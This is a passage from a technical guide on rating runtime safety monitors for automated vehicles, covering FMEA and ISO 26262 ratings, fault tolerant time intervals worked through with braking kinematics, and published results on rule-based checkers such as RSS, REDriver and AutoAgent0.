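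Barsalou compared the two systems on 10,000 simulated combinations of scores, using an RPN of 100 as the threshold for action. Of the 3,199 combinations with High priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a team using that threshold would not have acted on them. Another 625 combinations had Low priority but an RPN of 100 or more. The simulation made every score equally common, unlike real analyses, so the proportions won't carry over to an actual vehicle. Barsalou also warns against using thresholds, though some customers demand them. In the worked example, the RPN is 120 at D = 4 and 90 at D = 3, so a team facing a threshold of 100 has a strong incentive to argue for the lower score.

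Action Priority can give too little weight to detection. Quality Digest applies it to a drilling machine on which workers sometimes misplaced the part. For about $25, engineers wired the machine to run only when the part touched all three reference surfaces. Mounting errors disappeared and the detection score improved from 8 to 2, but with S = 7 and O = 8 the priority remained High. Quality Digest defends this result because workers may still have had to reposition parts frequently. Similarly, if a monitor has to stop a car every few kilometres because the planner keeps choosing bad paths, the planner still needs repair, even if the monitor never misses. But this means a team seeking a lower priority gets no reward for adding an excellent monitor to a system that errs often, even though such a system may need one most.

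### Hazard ratings without a detection factor

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, ranks hazards by severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid the harm). It does not use a detection score. The three factors together determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding.

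*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies this to automated vehicles in a depot. It identifies eight hazards by considering what would happen if each function failed completely, did too much, did too little or worked intermittently. It considers each hazard below 10 mph and at 10–25 mph, with and without restrictions on people entering the area. Speed and access therefore affect the rating directly, whereas an FMEA row would have to include them in the severity or occurrence score.

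Controllability, which is easy to confuse with detectability, concerns whether a driver or pedestrian could still avoid the harm once the hazard exists. An obvious failure can still leave them no time to move. ISO 26262 also rates a hazard as if the system had no safety mechanisms, because the rating determines how dependable those mechanisms must be. A better detector can help a developer meet the required level but cannot lower it. A supplier that claims its new monitor has reduced a hazard from level D to level B has probably counted the monitor in a rating that should exclude it.

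## Working out how much time a detector has

A detector in the car can prevent a crash only while the car still has room to stop or steer away. Anyone rating a monitor has to know how much time that allows, because a monitor that acts too late gets the worst monitoring score in the FMEA handbook. School kinematics is enough to calculate this time for the worked example.

### The last useful warning

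At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 m every second, so without braking it hits the stationary vehicle after 4.3 s. During the 0.5 s response delay it travels 6.9 m at full speed. Braking from speed v at deceleration a then takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 13.8 m here. The total stopping distance is 20.7 m, which leaves 39.3 m of the original 60 m. The car covers that distance in 2.8 s, and braking can't prevent the collision if the warning comes later.

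A warning at 2.8 s comes 1.5 s before the impact it warns of. This is the minimum lead time:

minimum lead time = response delay + v/2a

The formula doesn't include the distance to the obstacle, so engineers can calculate the lead time in advance for any speed and road surface. The table repeats the calculation for 80 km/h and for a wet road, assuming the car can brake at only 4 m/s² in the wet.

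| Speed and road | Time to impact | Stopping distance | Minimum lead time | Latest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 4.3 s | 20.7 m | 1.5 s | 2.8 s |
| 50 km/h, wet | 4.3 s | 31.1 m | 2.2 s | 2.1 s |
| 80 km/h, dry | 2.7 s | 46.4 m | 2.1 s | 0.6 s |
| 80 km/h, wet | 2.7 s | 72.8 m | 3.3 s | Already too late |

Raising the speed from 50 to 80 km/h on a dry road cuts the available time by almost four fifths, because the car arrives sooner and needs more road to stop. Above about 92 km/h, even a warning at the 60 m mark comes too late.

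Steering sometimes allows a later warning. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines "time to brake" and "time to steer" as the latest moments at which each manoeuvre still avoids the collision, and "time to react" as the latest moment for any manoeuvre on a chosen list. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) treats an evasive swerve as a constant sideways acceleration. With its values (cars 1.8 m wide, a 0.5 m gap and a sideways acceleration of at most 5 m/s²), the car has to move 2.3 m sideways, which takes just under 1 s at any speed. Adding the response delay gives a lead time of about 1.5 s. At 50 km/h that is no better than braking, but at 80 km/h it moves the latest warning from 0.6 s to 1.2 s. The next lane must also be free, and perception software that has just missed a stationary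 vehicle is not a reliable way to check this.

A monitor also can't assume straight away that a car that isn't braking has made a mistake. At the 60 m mark, the car needs only 1.8 m/s² to stop in time. Assuming it normally brakes at 3 m/s², it can wait another 1.5 s before it starts. A monitor that waits until the car has passed this point without braking has 1.3 s left, or 13 frames from a sensor that records ten a second. One that warns earlier will often interrupt a car that was about to brake anyway.

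Slow perception also uses up the available time. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with a distorted view of the scene. Delayed perception and missed detections each significantly raised the odds of a collision. The response delay in the formula should therefore run from when the sensor records the scene until the brakes act, including the monitor's computing time.

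### When the car can only slow down

A late warning still reduces the impact speed, unless it comes so late that the car hits the obstacle before braking starts. If the warning comes a time t after the last moment when braking could prevent the collision, the impact speed is √(2avt), for t up to v/2a. Impact speed rises fastest in the first moments of delay, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. In the worked example, a warning only 0.1 s late leads to an impact at 16 km/h.

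Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort such rear-end impacts into ISO 26262's severity classes, which run from S0 to S3, using injury statistics for belted front-seat occupants of the striking car. Their boundaries lie at about 19, 28 and 37 km/h. Applied to the worked example, they give:

| Warning after | Impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 s | No impact | None |
| 3.0 s | 21 km/h | S1 |
| 3.3 s | 34 km/h | S2 |
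| 3.5 s | 41 km/h | S3 |
| 3.8 s | 49 km/h | S3 |

Little more than half a second separates a safe stop from the most severe class. The classes somewhat overstate the severity because Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume that the striking car loses all of its impact speed in the collision. If both vehicles have the same mass, the striking car loses about half.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) includes simulations in which the main perception channel never detects an object and a second channel identifies it between 0.1 and 1.1 s before the collision. At the speed in the worked example, braking after any of these detections would be too late to avoid the impact. A detection 1.1 s ahead would still cut the impact speed from 50 to 31 km/h, but one 0.5 s ahead would not reduce it because the brakes would not yet have responded. For detectors in this range, the reduction in impact speed is a more informative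 measure than the number of crashes avoided. The same applies at 80 km/h on the wet road, where an immediate warning would not prevent the collision but would cut the impact speed to about 36 km/h.

### The fault tolerant time interval

Safety engineers call this time limit the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) cites ISO 26262, which defines it as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react to it within this interval. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) divides the available time into a detection interval and a reaction interval, which ends when the system reaches a controlled state. A wrong decision involves no fault in the ISO 26262 sense, but the same concept applies if the interval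 is measured from the wrong decision.

The end of the interval is harder to determine. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify and divide the interval but offers very little guidance on how. According to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, engineers commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

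In the worked example, the interval is better ended 3.3 s after the wrong decision, the last moment at which full braking avoids the collision. That leaves 2.8 s for detection and 0.5 s for the reaction. If a team instead ended the interval at the collision, at 4.3 s, a monitor that warns at 3.3 s and triggers the brakes at 3.8 s would count as acting in time, even though the car would still hit the obstacle at 34 km/h.

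In *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021) calculate an interval for trucks in a similar way. They decide how far the vehicle may acceptably travel because of the malfunction, then use kinematics to convert that distance into a time. For the car in the worked example, the distance would be the 60 m gap minus 13.8 m of braking, or 46.2 m, which the car covers in 3.3 s. The later proposal by Jones and colleagues replaces the distance with a computed hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as proximity, relative speed and visibility. The hazardous event begins when the score passes a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, but people still have to use some judgement to agree on the threshold.

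Where the situation is too complicated for a formula, engineers can measure the interval in simulation. *AVFI* (2019), a tool that injects faults into a simulated self-driving car, records the time from each injection to the resulting traffic violation. A safety interval has to be based on the shortest of these times, because the average can be badly misleading. AIAG & VDA (2020) corrected the handbook's definition of the time a malfunction can last before a hazardous event, changing "maximum" to "minimum". For an FMEA row about stationary vehicles that covers speeds up to 80 km/h, the team therefore can't use the 3.3 s from the worked example, because the interval at 80 km/h on a dry road is 1.1 s. They have to either accept 1.1 s or split the row by speed.

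### Why duration matters more than a single error

The worked example assumes that the car never sees the obstacle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate how many misses a car can tolerate if its detector loses the obstacle only in some frames. In their scenario, a car travelling at 54 km/h should stop for a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², which takes 15 s or 150 frames. Whenever the vehicle disappears from the scene model, the car stops braking and, if it has already slowed down, accelerates again. When the vehicle reappears, the car brakes as hard as it now needs to, up to 8 m/s².

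As the misses add up, the car gets closer at a higher speed, until it needs to brake harder than it can. A collision is impossible with fewer than 19 missed frames out of 150, whichever frames are missed. It becomes possible at 19, and from about 35 it can reach class S3. The calculation leaves out reaction delays, so a real car with the same brakes would tolerate fewer missed frames.

The count sets a limit on what can happen but doesn't predict a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima show that interrupting braking twice, for 4 s in all, leads to an impact at 6 m/s (22 km/h), as does a single 2.4 s interruption at the worst moment. A car could therefore survive well over 19 scattered misses.

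A detector with a high average detection rate may still cause a collision, for example if it sees the vehicle in 131 of the 150 frames (87%) and misses it in the other 19. A detector that missed 5% of frames at random would miss 19 or more in only about one approach in 5,000. But misses are rarely random, because the rain or unusual shape that hid the vehicle in one frame is usually still there in the next.

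Long misses can also be harmless. Kaul and colleagues found a case in which a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 s. They calculated the braking needed to avoid a collision at each moment, and it never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing down. Across two large datasets of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error. These figures probably make the detectors look safer than they are, because the recorded cars were not driving on the output of the detector under test. A car that relied on it might not have slowed down. Kaul and colleagues offer the method for screening errors and advise against using it in place of tests in which the car reacts.

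### Working back from the crash

Czarnecki and Kuwajima arrive at the limit of 19 frames by working backward from the crash. For each impact speed, they calculate the shortest total loss of braking that could cause it. They don't need to try every combination of interruptions, because a single unbroken one is always at least as bad as several short ones of the same total length.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then ask what input would have made the planner behave this way. In their model, the planner fails to brake exactly when the tracker, the software that links detections from one frame to the next, reports no vehicle. Nineteen time steps without braking therefore require nineteen without a tracked vehicle. The tracker keeps a vehicle in the scene model through short gaps in detection, so it can hide missed detections but never adds any. The detector must therefore have missed the vehicle at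 least 19 times. They call this a hazardous error pattern, meaning a description of the size and timing of errors needed to produce hazardous behaviour.

The reasoning has to stop at the detector, because nobody can calculate which images will make a neural network fail 19 times. Engineers instead test how often the pattern occurs with different vehicles, road layouts and weather, and compare the rate with an agreed limit. ISO 21448 also calls for them to identify the triggering conditions behind the errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be impossible for a neural network and that safety doesn't require it, provided the measured rates are low enough. Their position is reasonable if the test data contain enough unusual vehicles and bad weather. If they don't, the measured rate will be low because difficult cases are missing, and an engineer who has not looked for triggering conditions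 is less likely to notice.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to that software, whose tracker bridges gaps of nine frames and whose car normally stops within 56 frames. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collision in 100 runs, 24 caused one in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one every time. The model was cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost sight of the vehicle. The test covered only one braking scenario, and 100 runs without a collision can't rule out a collision rate of a few per cent with 23 misses. Even so, the results show that a few more missed frames can make a collision much more likely.

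By the same logic, the main system in the worked example can miss the vehicle in about 28 frames after the 60 m mark, at ten frames a second. A monitor with its own sensor could count the frames in which it detects a vehicle and the main system does not, and trigger the brakes well before the count reaches 28. Waiting for a few such frames would also avoid a hard stop every time the two briefly disagree.

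### Rating a monitor

The handbook's method for rating monitors is in a supplement called FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), which SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also includes. Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* explains that a frequency rating (F) replaces occurrence and a monitoring rating (M) replaces detection. The supplement has its own Action Priority tables. Because a system that notices a failure can make its effect less severe, the team may record two severities, one for the original effect and one for the effect after the response.

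The monitoring rating runs from 10 down to 1. These levels fix its ends and its middle:

| M | Monitoring and response |
|---|---|
| 10 | No monitoring, or monitoring and response that miss the fault tolerant time interval |
| 5 | The system or the driver can respond within the interval in very many operating conditions |
| 1 | Detection in use is practically certain |

In the 2020 corrections, AIAG & VDA set the current deadline at level 10 by replacing "Fault Handling Time Interval" with "Fault Tolerant Time Interval", and added the same deadline to level 5. In-service scales without a deadline can rate the same monitor very differently. A monitor that always recognises the missed vehicle 0.3 s before impact scores 10 on the handbook's scale but could earn the best score on Accendo Reliability's.

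Four versions of the worked example show how the rating behaves. The severity of the collision is 10, as before.

| Monitor | Outcome | M | Severity that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Impact at 50 km/h | 10 | 10 |
| Warns at 3.3 s | Impact at 34 km/h | 10 | 10 |
| Warns at 2.0 s in very many conditions | Usually stops 11.5 m short | 5 | 10 |
| Warns at 2.0 s, practically without fail | Stops 11.5 m short | 1 | That of an emergency stop |

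The last column follows from a rule that ReliaSoft's *FMEA > MSR* describes for its FMEA software. The milder severity counts only if M is 1. At any other rating the original severity applies, because the monitor may miss the failure, and the original collision then happens. Ansys's tool treats M = 1 the same way. A supplier who lowers the severity because of a monitor rated 3 contradicts the handbook's logic, although the better M may still lower the priority. Even at M = 1 some severity remains, because an emergency stop in traffic can cause a rear-end collision.

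The monitor that warns at 3.3 s gets no credit, although its warning comes early enough to remove about half of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. The rule is right for a row whose effect is "collision", because the collision still happens. A team that wants to record the benefit can add a row for a collision in class S3, which has a later deadline. Under Czarnecki and Kuwajima's boundaries, a warning by about 3.4 s keeps the collision in the worked example out of that class. It would be dishonest to give the monitor the same credit by moving the deadline in the original row.

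### Recall in place of diagnostic coverage

To choose between the levels, the team needs to know how much the monitor detects. The corrected handbook refers to an annex in the hardware part of ISO 26262, where the usual measure is diagnostic coverage. That measure suits hardware such as a memory chip, because engineers can list the ways it fails, estimate a rate for each and check which ones the diagnostics find. Nobody has such a list for wrong driving decisions. Their rate depends on the roads and the weather as much as on the car, and the software may change with the next update.

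The nearest substitute is recall, the share of unsafe moments that the monitor flags, which a developer has to measure on test cases. For the monitoring rating, only warnings that leave enough time should count. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 missed vehicles, but only 80 of them early enough for the car to stop. Its recall is 95%, but the relevant figure for M is 80%.

Published results seldom allow this conversion. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested a supervisor, software that watches for failures and brings the car to a safe state, in 47 tests with a single failure and 33 with several at once. The supervisor identified the right event in 94% of tests on average, and in one scenario the car came to a stop 1.07 s after detection. That stopping time is encouraging, but the car was probably moving slowly, since the one in the worked example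 needs 2.5 s. The paper measured time from detection because an anomaly that develops gradually can take a long time to detect, but M depends on that earlier delay too. The researchers also introduced the failures deliberately, so the 94% is little evidence of how well the supervisor would identify mistakes nobody thought of.

How researchers label unsafe moments can also distort recall. *EvoEye* (2026), which presents a learned safety monitor, labels a scene unsafe if a collision follows within a fixed number of seconds, and acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene. Suppose the limit is 2 s. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a warning 1 s before the crash counts as a success, although the car can no longer stop in time. At 80 km/h the car needs 2.1 s to stop, so any warning early enough to prevent the crash by braking comes in a scene labelled safe and counts as a false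 alarm. Tuning the monitor to do well on these labels would train it to warn too late. Setting the limit to the minimum lead time for each speed and road surface avoids the problem.

Recall also varies with conditions, which a single percentage doesn't show. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) estimates how often a perception component errs separately for groups of conditions such as weather, type of street and time of day, with an allowance for small samples. Developers could report a monitor's recall in the same way. A monitor with 95% recall overall might catch only half of the vehicles that perception misses in heavy rain, when the car in the worked example also has 0.7 s less to receive the warning.

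## Checking the planned path against safety rules

The simplest runtime monitors compare the planned path or the car's current motion with explicit rules, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. Unlike monitors that learn warning signs from data, they need no examples of past failures, and engineers can calculate in advance when they will warn. But they depend on the scene model, as the planner does.

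### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing it. In the worked example it is 4.3 s at the 60 m mark. A monitor that warns when the time to collision drops below 2 s leaves enough time at 50 km/h on a dry road, but not on the wet road or at 80 km/h, where the minimum lead time is longer than 2 s.

The measure also assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed. A car 5 m behind another at the same 50 km/h isn't closing the gap, so its time to collision is infinite and the monitor gives no warning until the vehicle in front brakes. The verifier in *AutoAgent0* instead simulates the car moving along its planned path and other road users moving along forecast paths, then checks for overlaps. It checks 1.5 s ahead for vehicles and fixed objects and 3 s ahead for pedestrians, or further if the car needs longer to stop.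 This accounts for the car's planned braking and turning, but the forecast still assumes that other drivers hold their present controls.

### The RSS safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed, starts from a worse case. The vehicle ahead brakes hard, and the car speeds up during its response time before it brakes. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which adapts RSS to road and weather conditions, gives the minimum safe gap as follows, apart from an extra margin for poor visibility:

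d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − v_L²/2b_L

Here a is an acceleration, and b is the letter for braking.

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe gap | 29.4 m |
| v | Speed of the car | 13.9 m/s |
| ρ | Response time | 0.5 s |
| a | Highest acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Braking the car is sure to achieve | 5 m/s² |
| v_L | Speed of the vehicle ahead | 0 |
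| b_L | Hardest braking by the vehicle ahead | No effect, because it is stationary |

The first two terms give the distance covered during the response time, 7.2 m. By then the car could be travelling at 14.9 m/s and would need another 22.2 m to stop. The last term subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead would cover while braking, which is zero here.

The gap shrinks to 29.4 m after 2.2 s, so RSS flags the car about 0.6 s before the last useful warning at 2.8 s. RSS then requires a "proper response", which *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) describes as braking harder than the assured minimum until the distance is safe again, or to a full stop if the other vehicle is oncoming. Even if it braked at exactly 5 m/s², the car in the worked example would stop 3.1 m short.

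Most of the 0.6 s margin comes from assuming that the car brakes at 5 m/s² when it can brake at 7. On the wet road, where it can brake at only 4, the margin disappears. RSS still flags the car at 29.4 m, but the car now needs 31.1 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 13 km/h. *VLM-CASE* therefore limits the assumed braking, b, to what the road surface allows. With b at 4 m/s², the safe gap grows to 34.9 m and the warning comes 0.3 s before the wet-road deadline, provided the car correctly recognises that the road is wet.

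RSS also detects a car that is following too closely, which time to collision does not detect. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the one ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the one behind needs a gap of 17.3 m, so RSS immediately flags a gap of 5 m.

RSS uses the current speed of the vehicle ahead and does not use any prediction that it will drive off. It therefore detects the missing brake command in the worked example if a wrong prediction caused it, but not if perception missed the vehicle, because RSS then has no gap to measure.

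### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time, within limits on speed and acceleration. The monitor calculates these sets for a series of short intervals. It accepts a plan only if the car's path stays clear of all of them and the car can then reach a safe state, such as a standstill. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) lists such checks among the existing ways to verify a manoeuvre before the car carries it out.

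In the worked example, the stationary vehicle might drive off or stay where it is. Its reachable set therefore always includes its current position, and the monitor rejects a plan that leads through that position. The method handles bends, junctions and crossing traffic more naturally than a single following distance does.

Reachable sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 6 m after 2 s, so the reachable set of one person on the pavement can block the whole lane. Engineers have to shrink the sets with assumptions, for instance that pedestrians don't run into moving traffic, and the safety guarantee holds only while people behave as assumed.

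### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events. Temporal logic can express these rules, unlike a distance formula, because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to statements about measured signals. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses it to check the plans of Apollo, an open-source driving system, against Chinese traffic law. One rule applies when the light is red and the stop line or junction is less than 2 m ahead. Unless the car is turning right, its speed must fall below 0.5 m/s within 3 s. The law is less specific, so someone had to choose these numbers.

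For each plan, REDriver calculates a robustness score that measures how far the plan is from breaking the rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the highest planned speed is 85, the score is 5. A score of zero or less is a violation. When the score drops below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point in the plan where this happens. It then calculates which variable would raise the score most, and changes it. In one example, the plan takes the car over the stop line as the light turns red. With a threshold of 10, REDriver takes the position planned for 6 s from now and moves it back 7.7 m.

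For the worked example, a suitable rule is that the gap must always exceed the RSS distance. The score starts at 30.6 m and falls by 13.9 m every second, so it reaches zero at 2.2 s. A threshold of 10 m brings the warning forward to 1.5 s, which is also when a car that normally brakes at 3 m/s² would have to issue the braking command.

Sun and colleagues ran Apollo 100 times at each of three simulated junctions, with and without REDriver. The table gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the traffic-light law.

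| Junction | Apollo alone | Best threshold | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

The check took less than 2.5 ms on average, a negligible part of the time available. With a threshold of 0.9, REDriver altered fewer than 8% of the planned trajectories at each junction, compared with between 17% and 52% at a threshold of 1.0. Many good trajectories have a score of 1, so the higher threshold triggered unnecessary repairs.

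These results are good evidence that software can enforce complicated rules quickly, but weak evidence that it prevents collisions. At the first two junctions, Apollo broke the law mainly by stopping when the light was green, and REDriver made it drive on. In the heavy traffic at the T-junction, Apollo's stop command overrode the repaired trajectory in some runs. Sun and colleagues also assume that the sensor data are accurate, so their results don't cover cases where the sensors miss a vehicle.

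In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) translate the UK Highway Code into rules that can be checked. Some checks apply all the time, while others depend on a reference event. When the car first enters the neighbouring lane to overtake, the check is whether the nearest oncoming vehicle is far enough away. When the car crosses the lane boundary to exit a motorway, the check is whether the indicator was already on, for example for the previous 5 s. Harper and colleagues found that some rules can't be checked from position and speed alone, because they also depend on what the car intends to do. They run the checks both in simulation and during driving, but on the road the data have to come from real sensors.

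### Choosing what to check, and where

Safety rules can also come from analysing how a particular car's software can go wrong, which a traffic code does not cover. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) derives its rules from a hazard analysis called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The engineer starts with the losses to prevent, such as a death in a collision, and works back to the hazards that lead to them, such as too small a gap between vehicles. The engineer then identifies unsafe control actions, such as a braking command that is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or too short, and writes scenarios that explain how each could happen. Each cause in these scenarios yields a condition to monitor.

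The cause also determines where the monitor belongs. Gautham and colleagues distinguish monitors for data, for the network and for the function of a controller. Applied to the missing brake command in the worked example, their method might give:

| Cause | Signal to check | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the vehicle | Lidar returns in the lane without a matching detection | Data |
| The detection reaches the planner late | Time stamps of the messages | Network |
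| The prediction software expects the vehicle to drive off | Gap compared with the RSS distance | Function |
| The planner brakes but the car doesn't slow down | Measured deceleration compared with the command | Function |

Gautham and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated emergency braking system. In one test, the braking controller was slowing the car, but a corrupted status signal indicated that it wasn't, so the speed controller kept the throttle on. The gap to the vehicle ahead shrank to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. A functional monitor at the braking controller detected the mismatch well before that. The monitors on the speed controller and the network detected nothing, because both parts were working correctly on the signal they received.

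In another test, malicious messages delayed data on the car's internal network. The network monitor detected the problem much earlier than the functional monitor did. The functional monitor checked that the car was slowing down whenever the time to collision was shorter than the time needed to stop. In the worked example, stopping from 50 km/h takes 2.0 s of braking, so this rule would fire at 2.3 s, half a second before the deadline. With the same brakes and response delay, it would fire too late at any speed below 25 km/h.

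The test covered only two injected faults in a simplified model, and both faults came from the same analysis as the monitors. The results support placing monitors close to the causes an engineer has identified, but the test did not measure how many causes the analysis overlooks.

### A simple checker for a complex planner

Engineers can inspect a short rule and sometimes prove that software applies it correctly, which they can't do for a large learned planner. The Simplex architecture, which Tsai and Hariri trace to a 1998 paper, pairs a complex planner with a checker and a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The planner drives as long as the checker accepts its proposals. When the checker rejects one, the simpler controller takes over, typically to slow down or stop. Engineers can then base the safety argument on the checker, the simpler controller and the switch between them,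 without having to prove that the planner is safe.

If the checker shares the planner's perception and that perception misses the stationary vehicle, the checker will still approve the plan to carry on. Such a checker can justify a better monitoring rating in the FMEA row for the wrong prediction, but not in the row for the missed vehicle.

*AutoAgent0* includes an experiment that separates the effect of checking from the effect of better scene information. It used SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, on simulated routes with unusual hazards:

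| Set-up | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With rule checking | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With rule checking and a corrected scene model | 0.050 | 74.0% |

Checking alone prevented most collisions, but the car often braked and then had no alternative plan, so it completed slightly fewer routes. Correcting the scene model reduced collisions and increased route completion, because it restored missed road users and removed false obstacles. The full system can also plan a way around an obstacle. Its success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3% when it used the simulator's true scene instead of its own scene model, so perception errors still caused it to fail on several routes in every hundred.

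### Giving the checker its own view

The usual remedy is a second perception channel that fails in different circumstances. In *AutoAgent0*, SparseDriveV2 uses six cameras, while the verifier gets its object detections from a separate detector that uses another camera, two lidars and four radars. An optional module checks for lidar returns that match no detection and for detections with too little lidar support. A disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong, so the module can send persistent disagreements to a vision-language model, which uses the camera image to determine whether to keep the object.

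Using different software on the same images is a weaker remedy. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* combines three neural networks with different architectures and tests them on about 6,300 images. The best single network and a simple majority vote each made 17 severe errors, such as reading a 30 km/h limit as 80. Adding up the networks' confidence scores, with more weight for the safer networks, reduced the number to 11. In a second random split of the images, severe errors fell only from 16 to 14.

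The three networks also failed together when the researchers strongly altered the images to cause mistakes. The accuracy of the individual networks fell from 94–98% to 47–57%, and the weighted vote reached only 62%. The weighted vote still made fewer severe errors than the best single network, 48 compared with 118. A simple majority vote made 338, perhaps partly because the system used the weakest network's answer whenever all three disagreed.

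All three networks had learned from the same images and received the same picture of each sign. If heavy rain hides an unusual trailer from a camera, three networks that use that camera will probably all miss it. Two channels that each miss one vehicle in ten may therefore both miss far more than one in a hundred. A supplier that claims credit for redundancy should be able to name the sensors and training data that the channels share.

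### When the warning loses

A checker may detect a danger in time and still not stop the car. In October 2026, *AutoAgent0* compared several runtime monitors around the same SparseDriveV2 planner. The test used 80 pairs of simulated routes, with a familiar situation on one route and an unfamiliar version of it on the other. Each method ran once per route, and all methods used object detections from the same detector.

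The RSS monitor sent a braking request when a distance became unsafe. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of driving. One of the two versions adjusted only speed, and the other adjusted both speed and steering. An uncertainty monitor slowed the car when the planner's candidate paths had similar scores. An adaptation of an earlier system, AESOP, used a language model to choose how to respond to unusual scenes, and a variant could use manoeuvres from AutoAgent0's library.

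AutoAgent0 checks every plan against its rules. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model selects a manoeuvre such as waiting, reversing or passing the obstacle. The verifier checks the resulting path and returns the reasons for any rejection. If no acceptable path is found, the car brakes.

| Method | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| RSS | 69.5 | 55.6% |
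| MPC, speed only | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| MPC, speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AESOP, adapted | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with extra manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. To succeed, the car must finish without a collision, traffic violation or timeout. All six alternatives lowered the success rate, but RSS raised the driving score, so it probably prevented some heavily penalized infractions while leaving the car stuck on other routes.

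In one run, animals crossed the road. RSS triggered a braking request, but the car kept to its original plan because that plan had a higher score, and later braking didn't prevent the collisions. In the comparison, each of the six alternatives could replace the plan only with a proposal that passed AutoAgent0's checks and scored higher. The score gives progress along the route as much weight as time to collision. Unless another rule vetoes one of them, a plan that stops the car immediately and a plan that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test have the same highest possible score, 7/12 of the maximum.

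This puts RSS at a disadvantage in the comparison, because standard RSS requires the car to brake. The figures are therefore weak evidence that RSS distances don't work. The cases with crossing animals are still good evidence that warnings can be useless when the monitor can't veto the planned path. When a supplier reports how often its monitor warns, the rating team should ask how often the car braked after a warning.

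AutoAgent0's safety gains were measured in a simulator that paused while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre. The median wait was 4.2 s, in which the car in the worked example would cover 58 of its 60 m. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that these gains don't demonstrate protection during such a delay on a real road. The rule check takes a median of only 79 ms for a batch of plans, so it could trigger emergency braking without waiting for the language model.

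### Dangers that collision rules don't cover

A checker can have accurate data and full authority to stop the car but still lack the relevant rule. For example, a vehicle that enters a closed lane may keep a safe distance from everything around it, so a checker that tests only distance could miss the error. Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes involved this kind of behaviour.

Tsai and Hariri tested the problem in June 2026 by corrupting the high-level commands in a simple highway simulator. The faulty commands made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up the budget for the trip. They ran each method 108 times with varying traffic and layouts. Three monitors that checked only driving safety, including a Simplex checker, detected none of these faults. With the Simplex checker, the car completed 44% of its missions and entered a restricted area in 31% of runs,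 the same as with no monitor.

Tsai and Hariri's monitor simulates the next few steps of each command and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or unable to complete the mission. It detected 59% of the faults, raised mission success to 73% and halved restricted-area violations to 15%. A monitor that checked the mission rules only against the car's current state detected 41% of the faults but left mission success at 44%, because it usually intervened too late.

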